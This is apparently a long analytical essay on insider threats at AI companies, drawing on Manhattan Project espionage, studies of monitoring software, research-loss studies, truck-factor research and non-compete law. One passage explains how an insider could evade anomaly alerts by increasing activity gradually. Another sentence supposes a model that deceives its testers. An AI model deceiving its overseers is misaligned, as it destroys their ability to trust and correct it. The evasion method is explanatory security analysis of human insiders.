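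The 70% figure describes when thefts happened, so treating it as a detection rate assumes that a reviewer who looks in the right period will recognise the theft. Moore and colleagues left the problem of telling theft from legitimate work for later research, so they give no false-alarm rate. They knew of no organisation that had tried the method. Their cases come from American courts, and thieves who copied files long before resigning may be less likely to get caught. Linwei Ding's main uploads from Google, for instance, ended about eight months before the company first questioned him.

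They also assumed that most of the harm happens after the thief leaves. That assumption fits someone who takes a method to a new job, but an employee who passes secrets to a rival every month may do most of the damage before she resigns.

### How monitoring software decides what is unusual

Behavioural monitoring software is meant to detect thieves who haven't resigned. For several weeks it records routine activity, such as log-in times, documents opened and data sent outside, and calculates a normal range for each employee. Suppose an engineer opens an average of 10 documents a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation) of 3. If the software raises an alert when activity is more than four standard deviations above average, opening more than 22 documents in a day will trigger one.

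An engineer who knows that the software flags sudden jumps can avoid being flagged. If the software keeps updating its baseline, she could open 5% more documents each week and go from 10 a day to 36 after six months without a sudden jump. Comparing her with colleagues in similar jobs would help, but the software would then also flag people who have unusual jobs or work unusually hard.

Monitoring software runs every day, so even a low error rate produces many false alerts. If each employee triggers one false alert every thousand working days, a laboratory with 3,000 employees gets three a day, or about 750 a year. If two insiders each trigger one real alert in a year, 750 of the 752 alerts will be false. Investigators who have checked hundreds of false alerts may be no more attentive than the guards at Y-12.

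Researchers who develop this software seldom have logs that contain a real theft, because employers don't like to share them. They often test it instead on synthetic data, which are invented records of a company whose staff include some thieves. The researchers know who the thieves are, so they can compare how well different programs find them. But a program may do well because the invented thieves behave more distinctively than real ones, or because the invented staff never change projects or work all weekend before a deadline. High accuracy on synthetic data is therefore weak evidence about how many alerts a real company would get.

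Better monitoring software won't help against leaks from memory. A researcher who plans to describe a training method to a rival opens the same documents as a loyal colleague, so an alert about those documents doesn't change the odds that she plans to leak. The software may flag her for reading files she doesn't need for her job, but it can't detect her motive for reading the rest.

Other signs sometimes reveal a leak from memory. In Herbig's study, 44 of the 209 people reportedly had unexplained wealth while they were spying. But a researcher who takes a method to a new employer earns a salary, so the income would not look suspicious.

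### How to judge an AI company's promises

An AI company's published policy on insiders is a commitment, and outsiders need other evidence to know whether the company keeps it and whether the measures work. The policy's scope matters as much as its list of measures. Protecting against an ordinary employee acting alone is much easier than protecting against an engineer with permanent access to the model weights, or against someone who works for a foreign state, so two companies could both promise to guard against insiders and mean very different things. A promise to protect weights also does not cover what researchers remember.

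Court cases provide a little evidence of how monitoring works in practice. By their own accounts, Google and xAI had both logged the copying they later complained about, but did not act on it in time.

A company that reports no insider thefts may have had none, or may have failed to notice them. It could provide better evidence by having trusted employees try to copy harmless decoy files without warning the security team. Bunn and Sagan recommend something similar for nuclear sites, where "red teams" look for ways insiders could defeat the controls. If the security team detected all of 20 realistic attempts, an auditor could be 95% confident that it would detect at least 86% of similar ones. The company could publish that result and its yearly number of false alarms without revealing what triggers an alert, though the test would cover only files.

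### What screening costs and whether it deters

People who fail a test may suffer even if the employer never accuses them of anything. The National Research Council warned that agencies might have to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees to improve their chance of catching one real threat. It also expected some skilled people to leave, or to avoid such work, because they feared a false result. If 5% of the 480 loyal employees who failed the laboratory's test resigned, the laboratory would lose 24 people, possibly including someone whose knowledge nobody else had.

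An employer might try to check fewer people by concentrating on certain nationalities. Suppose that 600 of the 3,000 staff come from a country that worries the company, and that one of the two insiders is among them. Those 600 are then four times as likely as their colleagues to be insiders, but 599 of them are loyal, and the company has stopped looking for the other insider. The polygraph may add to this unfairness, since there is some evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups can show the responses examiners expect from liars. People who feel suspected because of where they were born also have a reason to work elsewhere, and perhaps less reason to report their worries to the security department.

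The assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi is an example on the other side. After she ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in 1984, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her residence. She refused because moving them would damage her claim to be secular, and two of them killed her. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders shouldn't overrule security staff for personal or political reasons. However, the officials were responding to a recent and specific grievance, and moving the guards was a much narrower measure than treating employees as suspects throughout their careers because of their nationality. Hasan's case also suggests that employers can find plenty to act on in what people say and do.

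Defenders of screening reply that it can deter people even if it catches few. The National Research Council thought polygraph tests probably have some value in discouraging violations, prompting confessions and putting off unsuitable applicants. These benefits depend on people believing that the test works, whatever its real accuracy. The same belief can be dangerous if it leads managers to relax other precautions.

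The laboratory could deter spies without testing everybody with the sensitive setting. If it gave the strict test to 300 randomly chosen employees a year, only about one loyal person would fail, and everyone else would know they might be tested. This should deter people who volunteer to spy, as most known American spies did, more than people acting under threat.

How much vetting and monitoring deter spies is uncertain. Volunteers kept walking into foreign embassies to offer secrets even though newspapers had widely reported that the FBI watched the entrances. Hanssen was more careful and avoided FBI jobs that would have required a polygraph test, but he went on spying.

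## Archival studies of dividing secrets among staff

An employer that can't tell which employees are disloyal can still limit what each one knows. The best-documented case is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Several of its staff spied for the Soviet Union, so historians can compare what the rules allowed each spy to see with what he gave away.

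### Groves's compartments

General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". The US National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how managers enforced a strict need-to-know rule by dividing staff into small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work.

The Army applied the same idea to its factories. It split up blueprints so that nobody could tell from one part what a plant was for, and it divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Workers at one uranium plant received a plausible but false explanation of what they were making.

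Laboratories needed special agreements to exchange results. In June 1943 Groves negotiated one with Arthur Compton, who ran the reactor laboratory in Chicago, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. It allowed the two laboratories to exchange only information that would help them both, and it listed the permitted subjects and the people who could discuss them. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader had to travel to Chicago. RAND's fictional Dr. Chen faces a similar procedure at the highest security levels.

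Groves believed these rules also made people more efficient by keeping them to their own tasks. Many scientists disagreed. After a month at Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Condon decided he would be more useful back at his old company, and compared the policy to working with "three hands tied behind your back".

### The exception at Los Alamos

Oppenheimer obtained much looser rules inside Los Alamos. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, people there could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. The laboratory did not regulate conversation, though it urged everyone to think before speaking. It also held a weekly colloquium on technical problems.

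Oppenheimer insisted that the exchanges at the Los Alamos colloquium were essential for solving difficult problems, according to the Nuclear Museum. When Groves complained that the colloquium covered too much of the overall project, Oppenheimer argued that it was also good for morale. They compromised by admitting the scientific staff but not the technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from other sites, although Los Alamos needed this information for its work.

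The laboratory combined this openness with fences, passes and censorship of private mail. Its scientists were still careless, and night patrols collected about thirty unsecured documents a week.

### What each spy could give away

Of the known spies, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British mission, had the broadest knowledge of the work. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020) reports that he attended technical meetings across the laboratory's divisions and knew something about the work of every major division. He had previously worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating the kind of uranium that a bomb needs. He therefore knew how to produce the material as well as how to design the weapon, which was very unusual even among senior researchers. He gave the Soviet Union detailed written data on both.

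Stricter need-to-know rules might have kept Fuchs out of some meetings, but he needed much of what he knew for his job, and such rules can't keep a secret from the person who works it out. Carr and McGehee (2021) point out in *The fourth atomic spy* that he knew so much about the implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze its core, because he had played a major role in developing it.

Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, passed on a report about the laboratory's scientists and the basic science of the implosion bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) describes his material as less detailed than Fuchs's but important as a supplement and confirmation. A spy service that suspects one source might be mistaken or lying can check its information against a second source. Compartments don't prevent this if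 both spies work on the same problem.

David Greenglass was an army machinist who made moulds for the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that directed the blast inwards. The project divided its secrets among staff, so he didn't know he was helping to build an atomic bomb until his wife told him, having heard it from members of a Soviet spy network. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, reports that he then obtained information far beyond his duties. He gave the network sketches of his own work and a diagram of the whole bomb with a written explanation.

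Greenglass's lack of scientific training limited what he could pass on. When a Soviet official asked him for a mathematical formula for the lenses, he couldn't provide it. A courier who had collected papers from Fuchs and Greenglass later offered to visit both again, but his Soviet superior thought Greenglass wasn't worth the trouble. After the war, Soviet intelligence offered to pay for Greenglass to study at the University of Chicago, which rejected him.

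About 200,000 people worked on the American, British and Canadian projects, and the Joint Committee thought that only a few hundred could have given away the main secrets, partly because information was compartmentalized and partly because most employees could not have understood those secrets. AI companies have less of the second protection because many of their staff are trained researchers, and a good training recipe is much easier to understand than the physics of an implosion.

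The Joint Committee estimated that Fuchs, Greenglass and two other suspects had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The Department of Energy later estimated at least 12 to 18 months. Both are informed guesses, since nobody knows how quickly Soviet scientists would have progressed alone. The help was certainly substantial, because the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, had virtually the same design as the one the Americans tested in 1945.

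### Spies whom investigators missed

These comparisons include only spies who were eventually exposed. According to Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, the project's own history, written in 1944, claimed that investigators had stopped every espionage attempt before much information got out. By then Fuchs had been helping Soviet intelligence for more than two years. In 1951 the Joint Committee counted three people with access to atomic secrets who had definitely passed them on, and Hall was not among them. The public learned about him only in the 1990s, when the US government released decoded Soviet messages. Historians confirmed a fourth Los Alamos spy, the army technician Oscar Seborer, in 2019. Other sources are still known only by their code names.

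No known record shows what Seborer gave away, so Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, uses Seborer's rank and assignments to work out what he could have known. Seborer worked on the circuit that set off the bomb's detonators, and Carr concludes that his information was far less valuable than Fuchs's. This is probably right, but it partly assumes that the access rules held, and Greenglass got around them.

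If "a few hundred" means 300 people and they had access for three years, the Joint Committee's four suspects and Hall imply a leak rate of roughly half a percent per person per year, or a little over. That is more than twenty times the highest rate Grimes calculated from other scandals, but only about a quarter of the 2% in the earlier examples. Undiscovered spies would raise the estimate, but it may be too high as a general rate because, like Grimes's rates, it comes from a case that is known because secrets got out.

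Wartime motives also make the estimate a poor guide to AI companies. Most of the known spies were communists who wanted to help the Soviet Union, then an American ally, and few cared much about money. Project leaders found no German espionage during the war, though Germany had strong reason to want the secret. A researcher considering a better-paid job at a rival has very different motives from a committed communist or a German agent.

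### Why compartments slow research

The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that dividing information into compartments had delayed the atomic bomb by 18 months. He argued that scientists could have realised much sooner that they could produce enough uranium-235, the kind used in bombs, but had not put two and two together because "the two two's were in a different compartment". Szilard was a fierce critic of the policy, and his figure is no easier to check than the estimates of what the Soviet Union gained. James Franck, another physicist on the project, conceded in 1945 that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, but said the secrecy had wasted talent and precious time.

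To see how the delay arises, suppose a laboratory has 100 unpublished findings, and new ideas come from combining any two of them. If the laboratory divides the findings equally among ten teams, only 450 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or 9%, fall within a single team. A disloyal team member can then reveal only 10 findings instead of 100, but no team can see both findings in the other 91% of pairs.

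The laboratory can appoint a few coordinators who know everything and look for useful combinations. With ten people in each team and three coordinators, a randomly chosen leaker would know an average of about 13 findings. But a spy service would not choose at random, and a single coordinator could give away all 100 findings.

Coordinators are also hard to replace. In June 1943 an army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party" and suggested, among other options, training a replacement. Groves had him cleared the next month, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". Groves had studied the case and thought Oppenheimer was loyal, but he also had little choice if he wanted the bomb quickly.

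### Inventions under secrecy orders

The Manhattan Project's archives can't show how much compartments hindered its work, because the project was never run without them. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses wartime patents to measure a related effect. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order inventors not to disclose inventions that might help an enemy, and it withheld their patents while the order lasted. It issued more than 11,000 such orders, covering subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945, it cancelled nearly all of those still in force. The orders mainly kept inventions from other organisations, whereas compartments also divide people within one, but both keep researchers from seeing results they could build on.

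Because officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, Gross couldn't simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones. He used differences in how long the secrecy lasted. Most secrecy orders ended together, so an application from 1940 typically stayed secret for years and one from 1945 for only months. He measured later use by whether subsequent patents cited an invention. On this measure, he compared secret patents with others from the same technical class and filing year, then checked whether the gap changed over the war. Patent examiners supplied most citations in that period, so citations identify closely related inventions but don't prove that one inventor learned from another.

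Gross found that, among patent holders who had no contract with the government's wartime research office, secret inventions from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, relative to comparable patents. The difference appeared mainly in citations from patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and then faded. Long secrecy therefore seems to have delayed further work rather than permanently preventing it. As a check, Gross looked at applications that officials had reviewed but not made secret, and found no such pattern.

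He also found no detectable effect among the research office's contractors, or in the sample as a whole. Contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention, particularly with military suppliers. If that explains the result, a company might avoid much of the harm from compartments by letting teams easily request information from each other. But the contractors may have continued their research because the government was also their customer.

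Firms with a larger share of their wartime applications under secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the same fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts. Patent records can't show whether these firms stopped inventing or kept their inventions secret.

To find out whether the secrecy orders kept inventions from view, Gross tracked 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patents. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in other patents or in books than words from ordinary patents. Use of the words from secret patents jumped once the orders ended. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont, compared with about a tenth of those from patents that officials had never reviewed.

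This is good evidence that the orders, together with other wartime security, kept inventions out of print, but weak evidence that they kept foreign governments from learning about them, because spies don't publish what they steal. For example, a search of books published in 1945 would not have revealed that Fuchs passed on information about the bomb from Los Alamos that June.

Ceasing to publish on a subject can reveal that there is a secret. In April 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to warn Stalin after noticing that British and American papers on nuclear fission had suddenly become scarce. An AI company that stops publishing on a single subject could alert its rivals in the same way.

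### Who can notice that something is wrong

Compartments reduce the number of people who could notice a danger or an abuse. Groves applied his rules to Congress, and at first paid for the project from money already set aside for the War Department. By early 1944 he needed at least $600 million for the following year. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his colleagues then briefed seven congressional leaders, who helped get the money approved. Almost no other members knew what it was for.

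Congressman Albert Engel had heard rumours of waste, but War Department officials talked him out of visiting the Tennessee plants in 1943. In February 1945 he refused to approve more money without an explanation, and Stimson persuaded him not to object in the House by promising him a visit. That May, less than three months before the project tested a bomb, Groves guided Engel and four colleagues around the plants for two days, and they came back satisfied.

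Even senior officials knew little about the Manhattan Project. In an interview published by Manhattan Project Voices, Groves said that, as far as he knew, Harry Truman had learned nothing about it until he became president. In another interview, published by the Nuclear Museum, Groves recalled seeing no reason to tell a superior that his staff could not develop the barrier, a crucial part of the gaseous diffusion plant. He added that nobody in the superior's position should have let him go "freewheeling".

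Ordinary employees are even less able to judge a project as a whole. Suppose one team at an AI company finds that a new model sometimes deceives its testers, while another is preparing to let the model operate customers' computers. If neither team knows about the other's work, each may see only a routine problem. Szilard complained that dividing secrets in this way led to missed discoveries, and it can equally lead staff to miss dangers.

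Whistleblower protection, which stops employers from punishing people who report danger or wrongdoing, matters more when few people know enough to make a report. Suppose, using invented figures, that each person who knows of a danger has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If fifty people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 92%. If compartments reduce the fifty to three, the chance falls to 14%. Protection that raised each person's chance of reporting to 30% would then raise the overall chance to 66%. The same calculation explains why compartments reduce leaks.

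Defenders of strict security can reply that protected reporting doesn't require public disclosure. A company or government can authorise a few independent people to hear concerns from any compartment. An employee who trusts them has less reason to go to a newspaper, so the channel may prevent leaks. The wartime briefings support part of this argument, since the seven congressional leaders who learned about the bomb kept most of their colleagues from finding out.

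But those leaders heard only what the project's managers chose to tell them. A useful channel would let staff speak directly to the overseers and let the overseers question people in other compartments. This would add a few people to the small group who could betray everything. Without it, though, the managers might be the only people able to see a danger, and they may have reasons to ignore it.

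## Studies of what is lost when a key person goes

Compartments also leave fewer people who could carry on if a colleague left. How much that matters depends on how much other people's work suffers when someone leaves, and ordinary resignations are poor evidence of this. Suppose a laboratory's output falls by a fifth after its best researcher resigns. Her departure may have caused the fall, or she may have resigned because the work was already failing. Resignations can also understate the loss, because rivals like to hire from teams that are doing well, and such a team may keep improving for a while after someone leaves.

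Economists have avoided this problem by studying researchers who died young. These deaths are rarely related to how a project was going, so they are almost like an experiment in which people are removed at random. A researcher who has died also can't answer former colleagues' questions, hire away half the team or help a competitor.

### Co-authors of star scientists

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) began with 10,349 leading American life scientists, chosen for their citations, research grants, patents or prizes. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They had 5,267 co-authors at US medical schools, about 47 each.

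The co-authors' output might have changed anyway as they got older. To allow for this, Azoulay and colleagues matched nearly all of them with similar scientists whose star co-author had not died, and compared how the two groups' output changed. If the bereaved group's output had fallen from 100 to 95 while the other group's rose from 100 to 103, the estimated loss would have been 8. They measured output by counting published articles, giving more weight to those in often-cited journals.

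On this measure the co-authors' output fell by 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 13%. Part of that fall was the loss of papers they would have written with the star, and without those papers the fall was about 5%. It became statistically clear only three or four years after the death, and output showed no sign of recovering.

A 5% loss across 47 co-authors of equal output adds up to the entire work of two or three of them, on top of whatever the star would have produced.

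The absence of the star's work on joint papers explains little of the co-authors' loss. On average, co-authors had last published with the star nine years before the death, and those who had worked with the star often or recently did not lose significantly more than the rest. Working at the same institution made no clear difference, nor did the star's having sat on panels that review government grants. Co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost more, though this difference is only just statistically significant. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas.

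The star's field as a whole did not shrink in the same way. *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (Organizations and Markets, 2015) describes a later study in which scientists who had never collaborated with the star published 8% more in the field after the death, relative to comparable fields. Their extra papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

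A company might likewise benefit when a dominant researcher leaves and others get to try approaches she had discouraged. But the newcomers in the life sciences could read everything the star had published. At a company that keeps its methods secret, the newcomers would have to come from its own staff, and compartments may have kept them from learning enough to try.

### Co-inventors who weren't stars

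Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied ordinary inventors using US patent and tax records from 1996 to 2012. They identified 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger and matched each with a living inventor who was born in the same year and had applied for the same number of patents. They then compared 14,150 co-inventors of those who had died with 13,350 co-inventors of the living matches. The two groups' earnings and patents had followed similar paths before the deaths.

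Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors earned about 4%, or $7,000 a year, less than they otherwise would have. That is about half of what an extra year of schooling typically adds to a person's earnings. Their patents, weighted by later citations, were down by 15%. The records don't give causes of death, so some colleagues may have expected the death, but excluding inventors who had claimed tax deductions for high medical costs gave similar results.

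Jaravel and colleagues also checked inventors who had only shared an employer with the dead person, and ruled out disruption of the firm as the main explanation. Most of the fall came from inventions that the two partners could no longer make together. The fall was larger for people who had collaborated intensively. This pattern suggested that partners had learned to work together over several projects, and did not fit the idea that they had simply suited each other from the start.

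These partners lose what Jaravel and colleagues call team-specific capital, meaning skills, experience and knowledge that are useful only within one collaboration. For example, an engineer may have learned which of her partner's hunches to take seriously. This knowledge is tacit, and even if she could write it down, it would be useless to her partner's replacement.

An employer that worries only about its famous researchers will miss this kind of dependency, because the two partners may be unknown outside the company. Security measures such as rotating staff and dividing teams into compartments can also destroy team-specific capital, because they break up long partnerships. If the effect resembles that of a partner's death, the company would see only a gradual decline in inventions, which managers could easily blame on something else.

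### What fits in a conversation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe algorithmic insights as "often conceptually compact, broadly applicable, and easily transferable". The death studies suggest that not everything valuable a researcher knows can be passed on in a half-hour call. The survivors had spent far longer than that with the person who died, often over several years, but their output stayed lower.

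This is reasonable evidence that much of a colleague's value isn't passed on in conversation, but it does not show that all of that value is tacit knowledge. A scientist who dies also stops having new ideas, and her colleagues would miss those even if they had learned everything she knew. The co-inventor study is better evidence of tacit knowledge because the value of a partnership seemed to grow with practice.

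The two views are compatible because they describe different kinds of know-how. This table applies them to AI work, but its entries are judgements, since neither study of deaths covered AI companies.

| Know-how | Could a rival use it after one conversation? | What the old employer loses if the person leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tested setting, such as when to add code to the training text | Yes, with enough chips and competent engineers | Almost nothing, if a colleague knows it too |
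| The fact that an approach failed | Yes | The cost of trying it again, unless somebody recorded it |
| Diagnosing a training run that is going wrong | Only in part | Skill that a replacement needs several runs to learn |
| A sense of which experiments are worth running | Hardly | A source of future ideas |
| Habits that a team has built up over several projects | No, unless the team moves together | Some of what every remaining member could do |

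The main risk is therefore that insights which can be stated briefly will leak, and that tacit skill will be lost when the person who has it leaves. A rival who wants that skill has to hire the person, and neither a non-disclosure agreement nor a rule about what staff may say at conferences prevents that.

Many methods combine steps that are easy to describe with skills that a team has to learn. The steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback fit on a page, but a team that has never done it must still learn how to instruct the raters and how to notice when the model's ratings rise without its answers getting better. A leading laboratory that heard the steps could fill in most of the missing details from its own experience, while a beginner might spend months on them.

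### Resignations from AI companies

An employer can lose less when a key person resigns than when one dies, because the company usually gets some notice, can ask for a handover, and may even win the person back, as Google did with Noam Shazeer. But someone who resigns may also persuade colleagues to follow, which makes the loss larger.

Patent records suggest that such groups matter. Jaravel and colleagues looked at teams that applied for a patent in 2002 and at the other patents their members applied for between 1997 and 2007. At least one other member of the team appeared on 30% of those patents, and on 22% of those owned by a different organisation. People who move together keep their team-specific capital, the value that comes from having worked together. A rival that hires five engineers who have worked together for years may therefore gain more than it would from five equally good strangers,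 and the old employer loses that capital as well as the engineers' individual skills.

The loss may also show up sooner in AI than it did in medicine. Jaravel and colleagues found that patents declined gradually mainly in technologies where inventing takes a long time. In faster fields, the decline came sooner and still lasted.

Outsiders can't use news reports to estimate the harm done by departures such as Jerry Tworek's from OpenAI or the two from Google in June 2026. If the company's next model comes out late, a shortage of chips or a failed training run could equally be the reason. Azoulay and colleagues needed data on more than 5,000 co-authors to detect a loss of 5 to 8%, and nobody could see a change that small in one team.

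### The truck factor

In 1994 an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked users of Python, then a young programming language, what would happen if its creator, Guido van Rossum, disappeared. He had just come from a meeting where this was the main objection to using Python. Programmers later called this problem the truck factor, meaning the smallest number of people who would have to be hit by a truck, or resign, before a project was in serious trouble.

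Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, devised a way to estimate it from the records that software teams keep of who changed which file. They first give each developer a score for each file:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × *F* + 0.164 × *D* − 0.321 × ln(1 + *A*)

*F* is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, *D* is the number of changes she has made to it, and *A* is the number that everyone else has made. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each further change by other people count for less than the one before. A developer counts as an author of the file, meaning someone who could maintain it, if her score is at least 3.293 and more than three-quarters of the highest score for that file.

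Suppose Mira created a file that filters training data and has changed it 10 times, while Jon has changed it 4 times. Mira scores 5.51 and Jon 3.18, so only Mira counts as an author. If Jon had made 15 changes, Mira would score 5.14 and Jon 4.98, and both would count as authors.

The second step removes the developer who is an author of the most files, then the next, until fewer than half of the files have an author left. Here it is for a small repository with ten files:

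| Files | Authors at the start | After Mira leaves | After Jon leaves too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 | Mira | Nobody | Nobody |
| 5 and 6 | Mira and Jon | Jon | Nobody |
| 7 and 8 | Jon | Jon | Nobody |
| 9 and 10 | Priya | Priya | Priya |
| Share of files with an author | 100% | 60% | 20% |

Two people must leave before fewer than half the files have an author, so the truck factor is 2. If Jon had never worked on files 5 and 6, Mira's departure alone would have left only 40% of the files with an author, and the truck factor would have been 1.

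The method counts files regardless of what they contain. Even if File 10 contained the one trick that makes the whole pipeline work, Priya would not affect the result. The choice of files can also change the result greatly. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Apple computers, had an estimated truck factor of 250 when Avelino and colleagues included the thousands of short installation recipes that volunteers had contributed, and 2 when they left the recipes out.

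In their sample of 133 popular open-source projects, 65% had a truck factor of 1 or 2. The core of the Linux operating system had the highest, at 57. The researchers also surveyed the projects' developers. Developers at least partly accepted the list of main authors in 84% of the usable answers, but they at least partly accepted that the project would be in trouble without those people in only 53%. Most of those who disagreed said that somebody else could take over.

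### How often somebody takes over

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, tested that belief on 1,932 popular projects. They counted a developer as gone if her last change came at least a year before the project's most recent one. By this definition, 315 projects (16%) had at some point lost everyone in their truck factor. Of these, 128 (41%) gained at least one new main developer, usually exactly one.

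*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study on 36,464 projects, many of them much smaller, and found far worse outcomes. About 90% had lost all their main developers at least once, and only 27% of those had attracted a new main developer.

The size of the projects probably explains some of the gap between 16% and 90%, and the definitions explain some more. If everybody stops work on the same day, the project has no later changes, so the 2019 method would not record a loss. Nourry and colleagues counted anyone who had made no changes for a year as having left, which includes people who were only taking a break. Both studies also treat a finished project the same as an abandoned one. Neither percentage is a good estimate of the chance that losing key people will end a project.

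The projects that survived are more informative because of who took them over. Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 developers who had taken over a project, and their main reason was that they used the software themselves. They were able to step in because the code was public. An AI company that loses the only two people who understand a secret training program can't wait for a user to volunteer. It could hire a replacement from outside, but that person would start without the knowledge that a regular user of open software already has.

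The new developers also had trouble getting permission to change the code, because the people who could grant it had left. A company can prevent this without sharing secrets by making sure at least two people can grant access to each system.

### Code that its author didn't write

Calculating a truck factor means assuming that people understand the code they submit, and that assumption is becoming less safe as AI systems write more of the code. Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for files whose developers had included a link to a conversation with ChatGPT. In about three-quarters of 2,235 file-and-conversation pairs, the developer had added at least one line identical to ChatGPT's code.

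Cury and Avelino then took 24 well-known projects and simulated what would happen if the developers got no credit for some of their lines. Most of the scenarios measurably changed the results. Unlike the earlier formula, theirs counts lines and lowers a developer's score the longer she goes without working on the file. Creating a file adds 0.36 points to her score. Crediting her with 100 lines instead of 200 lowers her score by only 0.16, so she may still look like an expert on a file when an AI system wrote half of what she added. A year without touching the file would lower it by more than 1.1 points.

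The simulation assumes, without testing it, that people learn less from code they paste than from code they write. If this is true, some files may have a listed author but nobody who understands them, and companies that use listed authorship to measure their dependency will underestimate it.

It may also mean that know-how is moving out of people's heads and into chat logs, code and models. This is an inference, because Cury and Avelino measured copied lines, not where the understanding was. If it is happening, a departing engineer takes less with her, and the company can back up, lock and monitor what remains. But a log of every question she asked and every attempt that failed could be more complete than her memory, and a thief could copy it in seconds. The company would also depend more on access to the AI system, which someone else may own.

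### Remedies, and who learns the secret

In 2015, Avelino and colleagues asked developers what would soften the loss of their main authors. Documentation was the most common answer, with 36 mentions, followed by an active community with 15, and automatic tests and readable code with 10 each. Only two answers mentioned practices for sharing knowledge between people. Companies can also have people work in pairs, rotate jobs and train successors, but nearly all of these measures preserve knowledge by giving more people access to it.

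| Remedy | What it preserves | How it widens access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation | Steps, settings and failed experiments | Creates a file that a thief can copy and a reader can remember |
| Working in pairs | Those things, plus some judgement and habits | Teaches one more person everything |
| Rotating the job | Enough skill in several people to keep going | Teaches everyone who has ever held the job |
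| Training a successor | Skill, and knowledge of why earlier decisions were made | Teaches one more person, whom a rival may then want to hire |

Documentation works well for insights that can be stated briefly. It can record that 20% code in the training data worked best, and which settings didn't work, which people tend to forget. Few people need to read it while its author is still there, so the company can restrict access to it. But documents go out of date, and the author has trouble noticing what she left out. The company could check for gaps by asking a colleague who already knows the method to repeat an old result using only the document.

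Working in pairs is the better way to keep skill from being lost, because the second person gets practice as well as an explanation. It should also build the team-specific capital that Jaravel and colleagues found. This capital makes both partners more productive, but it also increases what the company loses when either leaves.

Rotation harms secrecy more than the other remedies do. If a new person takes over a job each year, five people will know the method after five years, compared with two if one person keeps the job and trains a deputy. A company that wants rotation mainly to expose wrongdoing could get part of the benefit with less harm to secrecy by rotating the job among two or three people who already know the method.

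Automated tests are a partial exception to the rule that protecting against loss means telling more people. They check whether a program still gives the right answer after a change. An engineer can use them to repair a training program without learning why its designers chose a particular setting, as long as the repair doesn't involve that setting.

A company can also find out how much it depends on a researcher, without sharing any secrets, by asking her to take two weeks off without answering messages and writing down what stops. If a training run fails and nobody can restart it, the company needs a second person who can. If her colleagues only lack a password, it can fix that the same day. Two weeks is too short to reveal the slower loss of ideas that the death studies measured, but long enough to show which daily tasks only she can do.

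## Natural experiments on limiting moves between employers

A company that finds it depends on one researcher will want to keep her, or at least keep her away from rivals until what she knows is out of date. Employers have tried to do this by contract for centuries. In 1414 an English dyer asked a judge to stop his former apprentice from setting up shop in the same town. The judge threatened the dyer with jail, as Marx and Fleming recount in *Non-compete Agreements*, a review of research on such contracts.

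### Contracts and court orders that delay a move

Nearly every technology company asks its staff to sign non-disclosure agreements, but it can rarely tell whether a former employee is keeping hers. It can easily find out where she works, so compliance is easier to check with a non-compete, which bars her from working for a rival for a set time. In a survey of 1,029 engineers that Marx and Fleming cite, the usual term was one or two years.

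A non-compete also restricts the use of skills the employee had before she joined. One speech-recognition specialist with 20 years in the field told an interviewer that her employer had added perhaps 2% to her knowledge in a year and a half, yet her contract stopped her from using any of her knowledge elsewhere.

Garden leave costs the employer more than an unpaid non-compete, because the departing employee stays on the payroll, but it is easier to justify. Besides helping to prevent leaks, it helps the employer keep knowledge, because colleagues can still ask the employee questions.

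In some American states, a court may postpone an employee's move to a new job even if the employee never signed a non-compete. The inevitable-disclosure doctrine allows this when the person could not do the new job without using the old employer's secrets. The leading case is the Seventh Circuit's *PepsiCo, Inc. v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond managed sports drinks at PepsiCo and knew its plans for pricing, distribution and marketing. In 1994 he accepted a job at Quaker, which made the rival drink Gatorade. He had no non-compete, and he had promised Quaker not to disclose other companies' secrets.

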